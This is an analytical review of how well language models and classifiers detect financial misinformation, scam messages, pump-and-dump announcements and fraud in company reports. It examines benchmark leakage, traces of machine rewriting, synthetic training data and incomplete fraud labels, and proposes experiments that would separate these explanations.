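But number changes make up 38.5 percent of the pairs, and Hoang and Nguyen acknowledge that a purely numerical change leaves practically no linguistic cue. If the test had the same mix, a detector that guessed on the number pairs and got everything else right would score 81 percent. Fact4ac made only 37 mistakes in 1,000 on the private test. Even if all 37 involved number pairs, it would still have got about 90 percent of those pairs right, while the professional got half. Some number rewrites do contradict themselves,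 because GPT-4.1 had to change every figure in a paragraph and the new figures may not fit together, but it's hard to believe that this happens in nine out of ten.

MFMDQwen sometimes accepted a wrong figure even when its prompt included the company's report, which makes it even less likely that the model learned to detect wrong numbers from style.

### Traces of the rewriting

A second possibility is that the models learned to recognise GPT-4.1's writing. GPT-4.1 wrote every altered paragraph in the collection and none of the originals, so a model could separate the two classes by its writing habits without judging whether a paragraph was true. The sentiment rewrites make this easy. The altered NIO paragraph describes efficiency as "sharply improved", brand awareness as "surging" and momentum as "robust". Number rewrites could also show GPT-4.1's habits, because it was free to rephrase.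 In one that the reviewers set aside, it changed a bank's "reiterated" rating to "maintained" while altering the price target.

This would explain why a very small model did as well as a large one, and why untuned models, which hadn't been trained to link polished prose with the label "false", did so badly. It would also explain the weak signal that the GPT-5 models interpreted in reverse. It doesn't explain the Hilton pair, where only the number differs, unless GPT-4.1 also chooses numbers in a recognisable way.

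Jiang and colleagues checked for superficial clues, but only on the task that provides both the original and the altered paragraph. They trained a simple classifier on differences in length, punctuation and the count of numbers, and on how many words the two versions shared. It did much worse than a typical language model at naming the type of alteration. All of those features compare an altered paragraph with its original, so the check can't show whether superficial clues are enough to detect an alteration in a single paragraph. A simple classifier trained on word counts from single paragraphs would test this better and take a few minutes to run.

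### Remembered partners

The third explanation is leakage between paired texts. If the original Hilton paragraph is in the training set with the label "true" and the altered copy is in the test set, a model could have memorized the rise of 11.2 percent and flag the copy because it gives 0.6 percent. It would then be comparing the copy with an original stored in its weights.

Hoang and Nguyen write that the task is "fundamentally intractable without prior exposure to the authentic counterpart". When they examined the mistakes on their development test, they found that the true versions were missing from the training set. They concluded that they should train on all the released data before the official test, but this would provide that exposure only if the official test contained counterparts of the released paragraphs. In a later analysis, they report that missed cases clustered among paragraphs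 for which neither version had been in the training set.

Their development split therefore almost certainly separated pairs. It is unknown whether the official split did too, since neither *icwsm 2026 fmd* nor Liu and colleagues' paper mentions keeping pairs together. The organisers required teams to upload their models for a "Model Cheating" check, but this was meant to catch models trained on the test set. A model trained only on the official training data could pass the check even if that data included the partner of every test paragraph.

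Partners could raise a model's accuracy to *s* + (1 − *s*)/2, where *s* is the share of test paragraphs whose partner (the other version) is in the training set. This assumes the model is always right about those paragraphs and guesses on the rest.

| Partners in training | Accuracy from memory and guessing |
|---|---|
| 52% (random split of the official data) | 76% |
| 70% (the most to expect in the development split) | 85% |
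| 80% | 90% |
| 93% | 96% |

A model can score very well by remembering training paragraphs, but a random split wouldn't put the other version of enough test paragraphs in the training set to reach 96 percent this way. Articles with several rewrites improve the odds, since a model may have seen any of the related versions. Even on generous assumptions, this raises the limits only to about 85 percent for the official test and 91 percent for the development test. To reach 96 percent, the models need another source of information, unless the organisers' files overlapped or their split deliberately put one version of nearly every pair on each side.

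Partners also may not help so reliably, because classifiers tend to give similar texts the same label. A classifier that had learned to label the original Hilton paragraph "true" might well wrongly give the same label to the altered copy, which differs by a single figure. To benefit from the leak, a model has to learn that a near-copy of a text it has memorized should get the opposite label, or else memorize the figure itself and detect the conflict.

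The strongest evidence that the models did learn this is the pattern of their mistakes, but that evidence is weak. Hoang and Nguyen give no counts. If the released data were the 1,805 paragraphs that Liu and colleagues trained on, the development test had about 270 paragraphs, and 96 percent accuracy means roughly 11 mistakes. Some of those may have been originals that the model wrongly rejected. The true version of an original is the paragraph itself, which was in the test set, so we would expect it to be missing from the training set.

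A mixture of the last two explanations seems most likely. Traces of GPT-4.1's writing would help the models score high on most paragraphs, and remembering a paragraph's partner would help with those like Hilton's, where the writing has no such clues. This is an inference from the arithmetic and a few reported mistakes, and one well-designed test could overturn it.

### An experiment that would decide

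Such a test needs two changes to the data. The first is to keep all versions of an article on the same side of the split and to separate the sides by date, for instance by training on articles up to September 2025 and testing on those from December. Keeping pairs together isn't enough on its own. The collection has about six articles per share, so a second report on the same Hilton results could give away the figure. (Leakage between different reports by the same company causes similar trouble in fraud detection.)

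The second change is to have GPT-4.1 also rewrite the originals without changing their meaning, under the same length limits, and to label those rewrites true. Both classes would then contain machine-written prose, so a model could not use it to identify the altered paragraphs.

| If the 96 percent comes from | Versions kept together, later dates in the test | Honest rewrites added |
|---|---|---|
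| cues of deception | stays high | stays high |
| traces of GPT-4.1's writing | stays high | falls towards 50% |
| remembered partners | falls towards 50% | may stay high, if the model remembers facts and not just wording |

Researchers should test the changes separately and then together, and report results for each type of alteration. An average could hide the fact that a detector is excellent at catching exaggerated sentiment but can't detect altered numbers.

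Rebuilding the collection for this purpose could introduce a new artefact. The public release contains only the altered paragraphs, with links to the originals on Yahoo Finance, as Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *RFC-Bench-Dataset*. Text copied from a web page may differ from the released text in punctuation or spacing, and a classifier would readily learn those differences instead of signs of alteration.

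Another version of the test needs no training, because Hoang and Nguyen have published their fine-tuned models with 14 and 32 billion weights. Somebody could take news from after December 2025, have GPT-4.1 make an altered and an honest rewrite of each article, and run the models on all three versions. The models could not have seen another version of these paragraphs in training. If they flagged the honest rewrites as often as the altered ones, they would be detecting GPT-4.1's writing rather than the alterations.

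Swapping figures between real headlines would provide a useful control. If Hilton's 11.2 percent is swapped with the figure in another company's headline of the same form, journalists have published both numbers and no language model has changed the wording. Over many such swaps, the genuine and altered headlines would contain the same figures in the same sentences. A detector that sees only the text should then be right half the time, and a clearly higher score would mean that something was still revealing which headlines were altered.

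## Do fine-tuned detectors recognise scams unlike those they were trained on?

Fine-tuned detectors often fail to recognise scams unlike those they were trained on, though the drop in performance varies widely. Topcuoglu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on public scam messages. When they tested it on a security company's own messages, it lost about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. Other detectors have performed better on data from a new source. Some of the highest published scores are little evidence either way, because language models wrote both the training and the test conversations.

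### From public messages to a company's

The public messages came from three places, mostly as screenshots whose text a program extracted.

| Source | Scam | Clean | Uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts asking "Is this a scam?" | 716 | 118 | 436 | 1,270 |
| Google Images | 300 | 151 | 164 | 615 |
| Paid workers on Mechanical Turk | 279 | 376 | 202 | 857 |
| Security company (private) | 31,081 | 9,374 | 19,536 | 59,991 |

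The paid Mechanical Turk workers were told to submit legitimate messages, yet annotators labelled a third of their submissions as scams. Either many workers ignored the instructions or the scams had fooled them. Mechanical Turk also supplied 58 percent of the legitimate messages but only 22 percent of the scams, so a model could score slightly higher just by recognising a message's source, for instance from a Reddit user's worried question beside it.

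The team fine-tuned on 400 messages with each of the three labels, 1,200 in all, and tested on 100 of each. The untuned models were tested on the whole collection, in which nearly half the messages are scams. Micro-F1 depends on the mix of labels, so the published scores before and after fine-tuning (0.470 and 0.543 for Mistral 7B) aren't directly comparable. Average recall across the three labels is a fairer measure because it doesn't depend on the mix, and it equals micro-F1 on a balanced test.

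| Model | Untuned, micro-F1 | Untuned, average recall | Fine-tuned, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.470 | 0.423 | 0.543 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.497 | 0.371 | 0.553 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.610 | 0.535 | – |
| BERT | – | – | 0.590 |

On that basis, fine-tuning added 12 points to Mistral's score and 18 to the small Llama's, compared with the 7 and 6 implied by the published figures. Some of this gain is probably luck. Mistral's score ranged from 0.350 to 0.543 across eight combinations of training settings, and if those are test scores, as they appear to be, the best of the eight overstates the model's performance. Listing twelve common signs of a scam in the prompt also raised the untuned Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.371 to 0.493, two-thirds of the gain from fine-tuning.

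BERT did at least as well on familiar sources as a far larger, 70-billion-parameter model given the same simple prompt, but it did worse than that model on the company's data.

| Model | Public data, average recall | Company data, average recall | Company data, micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.590 | 0.422 | 0.393 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untuned | 0.535 | 0.527 | 0.596 |

BERT's fall is far too large to be due to chance, and the company's label mix explains only a little of it, since BERT's average recall also dropped by 17 points. Guessing would give an average recall of 0.333. Neither model did well in absolute terms. Labelling every message a scam would have given a micro-F1 of 0.518 on the company's data, well above BERT's score and only 8 points below Llama's.

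Topcuoglu and colleagues conclude that large language models generalise better than fine-tuned ones. Their test can't quite establish that, because the two models also differ greatly in size. Running the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the company's data would have helped separate the effect of size from that of fine-tuning, but the study doesn't report this, and limited hardware and money ruled out fine-tuning the larger models. Twelve hundred messages is also a small training set for 25 categories of scam.

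The labels may matter too. About a third of the company's messages are labelled "uncertain", and the study doesn't include the company's criteria for that label. BERT had learned the public annotators' criteria, which may have differed from the company's, while Llama had learned neither. Both models are also old, and a current small model might well keep more of its accuracy after fine-tuning.

### Honest messages called scams

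A detector can also fail on a new source by treating clean messages as suspect. Llama 3 8B was an extreme case, recognising only 1.9 percent of the clean messages, but most of the untuned models had the same weakness. Recall alone doesn't show whether a model labelled the other clean messages as scams or as uncertain. The published precision and recall for all three labels narrow the possibilities to the ranges below.

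| Model, simple prompt | Clean messages recognised | Called scams | Called uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 85–87% | 10–12% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 11% | 24–28% | 61–65% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 20–28% | 40–47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 24–40% | 17–33% |

GPT-4 Turbo recognised only 11 percent of honest messages, almost as few as Llama 3.1 8B, but its mistakes were much milder. It mostly gave an undecided answer, which a product could turn into advice to check with the sender, whereas Llama 3.1 8B would have blocked nearly every honest message. The best model on honest messages, which the study calls ChatGPT 4o1 (apparently OpenAI's o1), recognised 58 percent of them. Adding the list of warning signs to the prompt raised Llama 3.1 70B's recall on honest messages from 43 to 70 percent but lowered its recall on scams from 92 to 87 percent.

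Fine-tuning a model to detect fraud doesn't necessarily make it reliable on texts unlike its training data. In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, Lu and Butler (2026) collected 175,430 scam exchanges that Reddit users had posted between June 2020 and December 2025. They asked four models whether each of these texts looked like a scam, and did the same with honest conversations. Only Mistral Fraud had been fine-tuned to detect fraud, using synthetic transcripts of fraudulent conversations. It had the worst precision, and wrongly flagged 60.2 percent of the honest texts. Llama 3.3, a general model, flagged 0.5 percent of the honest texts and missed 6.9 percent of the scams. GPT-5 missed the most scams, at 18.8 percent.

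If only 1 percent of messages were scams, fewer than 2 percent of the messages Mistral Fraud flagged would be scams, even if it caught every scam.

Both halves of this test have weaknesses. The honest conversations came from Topical-Chat, a collection of chats about general subjects, and contain nothing like a bank alert or a courier's notice. Small talk should be easy to recognise as honest, so Mistral Fraud's result is worse than it looks, and Llama 3.3 looks better than it would on harder messages. The closely related Llama 3.1 70B called at least 24 percent of the clean messages scams in the other study, where many of the clean messages presumably resembled the notices that scammers imitate.

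Lu and Butler describe filters that removed selfies, emails and unreadable images from the scam data, but none that removed harmless messages. Topcuoglu and colleagues had annotators check posts from r/Scams, one of the forums the data came from, and only 56 percent were clearly scams. Those posts came from a section for people who weren't sure whether something was a scam, so the share in the larger collection should be higher. Still, some of the "missed" scams were probably harmless messages that the models classified correctly.

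### How synthetic training can cause false alarms

Lu and Butler don't explain why Mistral Fraud distrusted ordinary chat. Synthetic training data could produce this result in more than one way, which is easiest to see from the odds that a detector assigns to a text *x*:

P(scam | *x*) / P(honest | *x*) = [P(*x* | scam) / P(*x* | honest)] × [P(scam) / P(honest)]

The last ratio reflects how common scams were in the training data. If nearly all the transcripts were fraudulent, the model learns to expect fraud and labels a text with no evidence either way as a scam.

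The ratio before it reflects how much more typical the text is of scams than of honest conversations. A model trained only on generated transcripts learns this ratio for generated transcripts. Real people interrupt themselves, change the subject and misspell words, so their chat may resemble neither class, and training then doesn't determine how the model will classify it. If the honest examples were all polite calls about an account, for instance, the model may have learned to classify only a narrow range of conversations as honest and a broad range as fraud.

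Running Mistral Fraud on honest conversations from the generator that produced its training data could tell these causes apart. If it flagged most of them too, its threshold for flagging scams would be too low, and raising it might fix the problem. If it flagged only real people's chat, the cause would be the difference between generated and real text.

A detector tuned on synthetic messages can raise false alarms on real ones. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (Ismail, Ibrahim and Mahmoud, 2026) describes a student project that combined several detectors of phishing email. The team set the alarm threshold on synthetic emails, and on real data it produced false alarms for about 21 percent of honest messages.

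### Near-perfect scores on generated conversations

Developers use synthetic conversations mainly because real ones are private. The security firm that produced the data in *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026), for example, could not share its customers' calls, so it generated imitations of real fraud investigations. Detectors often do extremely well on such data. Hossain and colleagues tested theirs on four collections by one creator, who publishes as BothBosu.

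| Collection | How its creator made it | F1, BiGRU | F1, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Llama 3 70B wrote phone calls | 0.9996 | 1.0000 |
| SSC | a model from the company Gretel wrote them | 0.9994 | 0.9901 |
| SASC | Llama 3 70B, with varied personalities for the person called | 0.9979 | 0.9916 |
| MASC | several AI agents talked to one another | 0.9992 | 0.9932 |

Hossain and colleagues credit the success of BiGRU, a small network of a kind older than BERT, to its ability to track the order of a conversation. They may be right, but its results on SSD may have a much simpler explanation. SSD seems to be the set of 1,600 dialogues, half of them scams, that *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) also uses. The scam calls are about topics such as Social Security numbers, refunds, technical support and rewards, while the honest calls are about topics such as deliveries, insurance and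 wrong numbers. If the topics overlap as little as this description suggests, a model can label a call by its topic without detecting any deception.

A detector that learned this shortcut from SSD would treat delivery notices and apparent wrong numbers as signs of a legitimate message, so it would tend to miss scams of both kinds outside the collection. Fake delivery notices were among the most common scams that Topcuoglu and colleagues found, making up 121 of the 1,026 they sorted by type. Investment fraud commonly opens with an apparent wrong number, and Lu and Butler report that their four models missed these conversations more often than any other scam.

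A detector that scores well on one generated collection may score poorly even on another generated collection. Hossain and colleagues also fine-tuned LlamaGuard 2, which labelled every conversation in SSC correctly but flagged 70 to 84 percent of the honest conversations in the other three collections.

Generated text isn't always easy to classify. In *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (2026), eight models predicted which of three outcomes each of 3,201 generated text-message scams against older people would have. The best model was 72.5 percent accurate. All of these conversations are scams, so the models could not rely on differences in subject between scams and honest calls. This fits the idea that the near-perfect scores come from how the creators wrote the two classes.

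A better compromise is to test on both generated and real conversations and report the results separately. ConScamBench-278, the benchmark in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026), includes generated scams and real ones from public archives. The paper also adds a second collection of real romance fraud.

### From one source to another

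The most dramatic failure on a new source comes from the student project. An early version of its DistilBERT detector caught 98.6 percent of the phishing in its own test set and 0.8 percent of a separate set of real phishing emails, about 3 out of 369. Ismail and colleagues then rebuilt the training data:

- They moved about 85 percent of the real phishing emails into the training set.
- They limited how much any one source could contribute.
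- They paired difficult phishing emails with nearly identical honest ones, so that the model had to learn what differed.

Recall on the remaining real phishing rose to 87.3 percent. This is a real improvement, since variants of the same campaign were kept on one side of the split, but it doesn't show transfer to a new source, because the new model had trained on emails from the same collections. The score on the ordinary test set fell slightly, from 98.6 to 97.8 percent, so anyone who looked only at that score would have chosen the earlier version, which missed nearly all the real phishing.

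Such failures occur partly because detectors learn the style of honest messages in a particular collection. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on office emails from the energy company Enron, either alone or with two other collections. They tested each model on the same mix of sources as its training data, so their published scores don't measure transfer. But they also examined which words led to the best model's mistakes. In one case, Gemma 2 9B accepted a commercial security newsletter that was labelled as spam, because words such as "Security" and "Industry News" outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". Bobe and colleagues conclude that the model equated a formal, professional style with honesty. This is a serious weakness for detecting financial fraud, because fake brokers try to sound like real ones.

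Sometimes a detector still ranks messages from a new source quite well, but its threshold is wrong. *Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications* (2026) tested simple models that score emails using lists of telling words, leaving out one source at a time during training. Over the four left-out sources that had both honest and malicious emails, the area under the ROC curve averaged 0.71, nearly the same as the 0.73 from an ordinary random split. On another source, which contains only phishing, one model caught only 29 percent of the emails at its default threshold. These were not language models, but the difference between a bad threshold and bad ranking applies to any detector. An operator can correct a bad threshold with a modest number of labelled messages from the new source, but a detector that no longer ranks messages well has to be retrained.

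Two other studies are more encouraging. In *Scam Shield* (2025), a Llama model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on deliberately altered scams, was 88 and 82 percent accurate on two other scam datasets. These figures are harder to interpret without the share of scams in each dataset and the untuned model's scores. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a BERT detector did well on 913 scam texts from Smishtank, a collection of messages submitted by the public, even on the texts least like its training messages. Its training set spans 2012 to 2024 and, by the researchers' measurements, already covers most of the range of messages in Smishtank. That breadth is probably why it succeeded where the BERT trained on 1,200 messages failed. But all 913 texts were malicious, so the test couldn't measure false alarms.

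### Investment promotions

Pump-and-dump schemes present a different problem, because the organisers' messages may go to willing participants. The organisers buy a thinly traded asset, persuade a crowd to buy it, and sell at the higher price. With cryptocurrencies, they often do this openly on the messaging service Telegram. They announce a time in advance, then reveal the coin, and participants race to buy it.

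For *PumpSense*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) collected 283,017 messages from 39 such groups and labelled the 2,246 that started a pump. Their detectors classified each message by reading it with the five messages before it and the five after. They trained the detectors on the oldest 60 percent of the messages and tested them on the newest 20 percent, which contained 420 pump announcements. The last two columns below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

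| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3, a relative of BERT, trained on the task | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 328 | 40 |
| LightGBM, using word frequencies | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 370 | 151 |
| GPT, untuned | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 260 | 123 |

These scores are strong, and an artificially balanced test did not inflate them, since fewer than 1 percent of the messages were announcements. The untuned model's result varied a lot with the prompt and the model version, and a newer version might close the gap. LightGBM is a fast method with no built-in knowledge of language, but the wording made the announcements easy to detect. The phrase "minutes left" appeared in 41 percent of the announcement texts and 2 percent of the others.

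The test measures how well the detectors handle messages later than those in the training data, but not messages from new organisers. Ten groups were behind about 70 percent of the pumps, and the same groups can appear in both training and test data, so the detectors may have learned their habitual phrases. Training on some groups and testing on the rest would show how much this affects the results. Including the five messages that follow each one is also a problem for live use, because moderators tend to comment on a pump once it has begun. Mahrous and Di Pietro also tested windows without these five messages. The best result came from a window that included them, but the scores for all the larger windows were close.

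Another approach is to predict which coin will be pumped before the organisers name it. In *Real-Time Machine Learning Detection of Telegram-Based Pump-and-Dump Schemes*, Bolz, Patsias and colleagues (2024) ranked 50 coins before each of 43 pumps. The right coin was in the top five 24 times, compared with about four expected from random guessing.

Both studies depend on knowing which groups to watch. *Don't You Know, Pump it Up! Investigating Cryptocurrency Manipulation in Telegram-Driven Activity* (2026) proposes avoiding this need by looking for sudden bursts of talk about a coin across large public channels and then checking whether its price moved as it would in a pump. However, genuine news also causes bursts of talk and price jumps.

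Paid promotion of a share on social media is harder to detect than a coin pump organised in a Telegram group with a countdown, because the post may contain nothing false and only leave out the payment. Success in detecting coin pumps is therefore weak evidence that a detector would recognise paid promotion.

Models do better with cruder pitches. ChatGPT 4o1 recognised 58 of the 64 investment scams in Topcuoglu and colleagues' collection. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) compares models with people on descriptions of doubtful investments. One describes a private fund that has returned 12 percent a year for nine years without a loss and has a small auditor whose credentials nobody can verify. Another describes a land scheme and states that the seller isn't registered with any financial regulator. A model that rejects these investments can reason from warning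 signs it is given, but a real promoter would leave most of them out of the advertisement.

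## Can models find fraud in company reports?

Published tests suggest that models can't reliably find fraud in company reports. Classifiers given only the managers' prose from US annual reports either caught few frauds or raised many false alarms. On Japanese reports, the best language model was only slightly better than logistic regression at ranking fraudulent reports above the rest. The labels used in these tests are also incomplete, so the scores may be inaccurate.

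### How an enforcement release becomes a label

A reader can seldom tell from a report alone that it is fraudulent, so researchers start with companies that a regulator has already caught and then examine their reports. Amin and Aßenmacher (2025), in *Do Companies Reveal Their Own Fraud?*, used SEC enforcement releases to identify these companies. They published what they believe is the first open dataset of US management discussions with fraud labels.

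Amin and Aßenmacher began by matching releases to companies. Of the 3,317 releases available in May 2025, 1,223 concerned companies. They kept a case only if the SEC had named the company itself as a violator and the company had filed an annual or quarterly report during the fraud. That left 570 periods of fraud at 534 companies.

Next they dated each fraud, which took some guesswork because many releases are vague. If a release put the start at the "beginning" of a year, they chose the first quarter. If it gave only years, they counted those financial years in full. The dataset marks such dates as uncertain.

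Finally, they labelled an annual report as fraudulent if its financial year ended during the fraud, or if the fraud ended during that year. Liu and colleagues describe a case at the newspaper group Tribune, where two papers inflated their circulation figures from at least January 2002 to March 2004. Under this rule, three of Tribune's annual reports would count as fraudulent, including the one for 2004, although the fraud covered only three months of that year.

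The full dataset has 89,453 filings from 1992 to 2025, of which 2,598 (2.9 percent) have the fraud label. Many filings have no management discussion or only refer the reader to another document for it. Excluding these leaves 68,894 discussions, of which 1,596 (2.3 percent) have the label.

The label covers corruption and theft of company assets as well as misleading accounts. A bribe paid abroad, for example, may leave no trace in the managers' explanation of their results. The dataset records the type of wrongdoing and the legal provisions each company broke, so a researcher can use a narrower definition.

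### What the labels miss

A company that has never been caught committing fraud is labeled honest. The "honest" class therefore contains an unknown number of frauds, and when a detector correctly flags one of them, the result counts as a false alarm.

Suppose the SEC eventually exposes a share *c* of all frauds, and that exposure has nothing to do with what the reports say. Then

measured precision = *c* × true precision

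If a detector flags 100 reports and 60 of them are fraudulent, but the SEC exposes a third of frauds, only 20 of the flagged reports will be labeled as fraud. The detector's measured precision will be 20 percent, although its true precision is 60 percent.

Exposure is probably not random, though. Most frauds come to light through tips from people in or near the scheme, according to a fraud examiners' association cited by Amin and Aßenmacher. Such tips must be more likely at some companies than at others, so a model trained on these labels may partly learn which frauds get caught.

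Labels also arrive late. In this dataset, detection came on average 6.5 years after a fraud began and 3.5 years after it ended. The share of reports with a fraud label falls steeply in recent years:

| Year | Filings | Labelled fraudulent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2,083 | 213 | 10.2% |
| 2011 | 3,021 | 86 | 2.8% |
| 2019 | 3,990 | 51 | 1.3% |
| 2022 | 4,991 | 11 | 0.2% |
| 2024 | 4,978 | 0 | 0% |

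Some of the fall in recorded fraud since the 2001 peak may be real, because that peak followed the dot-com bubble. But it's hard to believe that fraud had disappeared by 2024. A model trained on recent reports would learn from thousands of examples labelled honest that nobody has finished investigating.

*Unearthing Financial Statement Fraud* proposes a label based on news coverage, meant to reflect frauds that no authority has yet confirmed. This could fill some of the gaps, but it probably introduces its own bias, since journalists write more about large companies than small ones.

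### Recognising the company instead of the fraud

The frauds in the US dataset lasted about three years on average, so one scheme usually affects several annual reports. Those reports name the same products and subsidiaries, and companies often reuse whole paragraphs from one year to the next. If a researcher splits the reports at random into training and test sets, a model can match a test report to the same company's reports in the training set and repeat their label.

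This happens very often. If a fraud covers *n* reports and a share *t* of all reports goes into the training set, the chance that a fraudulent test report has at least one companion in training is about

1 − (1 − *t*)^(*n* − 1)

With three reports from the same fraud and 80 percent of the data used for training, that probability is 1 − 0.2², or 96 percent. The shortcut is also easy to learn because two reports from the same fraud have the same label, unlike a news paragraph and its altered copy.

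Researchers can block the shortcut by keeping all of a company's reports in either the training set or the test set. A model could still train on frauds from 2015 and be tested on reports from 2005, though a detector in real use can't learn from future frauds. Splitting by date prevents this but lets the same company appear in both sets.

| Split | Same company on both sides? | Training on later years? |
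|---|---|---|
| Random | yes | yes |
| By company | no | yes |
| By date | yes | no |
| By company and date | no | no |

Even the last row doesn't account for late labels. A detector built in 2011 can learn only from frauds that the authorities had exposed by then. By 2023, researchers studying accounting misstatements had proposed an evaluation that focuses on the rare class, preserves time order and allows for delays in detection. They found that the choice of evaluation significantly affects how well systems perform.

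Amin and Aßenmacher follow part of this advice. They trained on reports up to 2008 and tested on those from 2011, leaving a gap because half of the frauds in their data came to light more than about 3.2 years after they ended. But their training set contains all 937 fraud-labelled discussions from 1993 to 2008, including any that the SEC exposed only after 2011. They also didn't keep each company's reports in a single set, so a long fraud could appear in both. Both choices should make the test easier than real use.

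*Financial statement fraud detection via large language models* (2025) introduces DeepFraud, which tracks how a company's paragraphs, word frequencies and financial ratios change over time. Using a company's past reports this way isn't necessarily leakage, because they are public and an auditor could make the same comparison. It would become leakage if the model also learned from an earlier year's fraud label before anyone had exposed the fraud. On reports from 1995 to 2024, DeepFraud did better on average than competing methods, though many frauds from the last few years of that period probably have no label yet.

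### What the managers' prose reveals

The text of company reports may contain signs of fraud. Hoberg and Lewis, whose 2017 study inspired the Munich dataset, found that fraudulent companies' management discussions differ from those of similar companies and from those the same companies wrote in honest years.

Amin and Aßenmacher tested two standard classifiers, random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees. They gave the classifiers the text of the discussions in several forms, including embeddings and topic shares. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces to summarise a text. Topic shares show how much of a discussion belongs to each topic, where a topic is a group of words that tend to occur together. The 2011 test had 64 fraudulent discussions and 2,344 others.

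| Input | Random forest: ROC area | Precision | Recall | XGBoost: ROC area | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| ModernBERT embeddings | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 29 topics | 0.68 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 100 topics | 0.59 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
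| Tabular data, no text | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The random forest was 97 percent accurate with either embeddings or topics, but it caught no fraud. XGBoost with 29 topics caught about 18 of the 64 frauds and raised around 240 false alarms. The areas under the ROC curve are a little more encouraging. An area of 0.68 means that a model ranks a fraudulent discussion above an honest one about two times in three, so the text does contain a weak signal.

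The tabular data gave the best results, but this probably isn't evidence that accounting ratios help detect fraud, because the dataset contains no accounting figures. Its columns include the company's name, location, industry and state of incorporation, along with filing dates and types. Amin and Aßenmacher don't list the columns they used, but several of these could help a classifier recognise a company that was already committing fraud in 2008. The test set for the tabular data also includes filings without a usable discussion, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for the text.

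A fine-tuned language model might still do better. The embeddings came from small models that had not been trained to detect fraud. Those models also cannot process the average discussion all at once, because it has more than 8,000 words, not counting common words such as "the".

### Japanese reports and the random forest

*EDINET-Bench* tests larger models on more of each report. Its fraud labels come from amended annual reports, in which Japanese companies have to state why they are correcting the original. Of 6,712 amended reports, 668 were corrected for reasons that pointed to fraud. For non-fraudulent examples, the researchers picked 700 other companies at random and took one report from each. Parsing errors reduced the dataset to 534 fraudulent and 555 non-fraudulent reports.

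They kept each company on one side of the split, with 865 reports for training and 224 for testing. The general models answered without task training, while the classical models and a small Llama learned from the training set. These are the areas under the ROC curve, with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for the fullest input:

| Model | Financial summary | All tables | Tables and text | MCC, tables and text |
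|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

With 224 test reports, the margin of error on each area is about 6 points, so the order of the top models is uncertain. The language models tested are also well behind current ones. Still, a random forest given a short financial summary did as well as any of them given the whole report.

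The tiny fine-tuned Llama beat every untuned language model in the study, including GPT-5, when it received only the tables. When it also received the text, its score fell to little better than chance. A full report runs to about 30,000 tokens, and 865 examples are probably too few for such a small model to learn which parts are relevant.

GPT-5's low MCC is partly a threshold problem. Its area under the curve was 0.67, the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an MCC of 0.25. GPT-5 therefore ranked the reports about as well, but its cutoff for labelling a report fraudulent was poorly placed. The prompt may have contributed, because it stated that an accountant had verified the report and that the figures were consistent, and directed every model to look for problems outside the numbers. A cautious model could easily answer "no fraud" on that basis, although many fraudulent reports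 have also passed an audit. The prompt also steered the models away from the figures that the random forest used.

The random forest may not have learned much about fraud, either. In the logistic regression, large total assets were among the strongest signs of an honest report. The honest companies were a random sample, not matched to the fraudulent ones by size or industry, so a classifier could score well by flagging small companies. Some language models similarly cited a well-known audit firm as a reason to trust a report.

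More than half of the test reports are fraudulent, compared with about 1.6 percent if we divide the 668 fraud cases by the 41,691 annual reports that the researchers collected. The random forest's best MCC is 0.38. On balanced data, a detector would get that score if it flagged 69 percent of fraudulent reports and correctly cleared 69 percent of the rest. If only 1.6 percent of reports were fraudulent, just 3 or 4 of every 100 that this detector flagged would be fraudulent.

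### Did the models remember the scandals?

Putting each company in either the training set or the test set, but not both, doesn't help if a language model's original training data covered the scandal. To check for this, *EDINET-Bench* tested whether models could name the company from its financial tables, and none was right more than 5 percent of the time. It also compared scores by financial year. A model that had memorized old cases should do worse on recent ones, but there was no such decline.

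These results are reassuring about the tables but are weaker evidence about the text, which the naming test left out and which may identify the company through its history or products. Adding the text raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's area from 0.63 to 0.73. The researchers attribute such gains to useful signals in the narrative. They may be right, but repeating the naming test with the text included would be an easy way to check.

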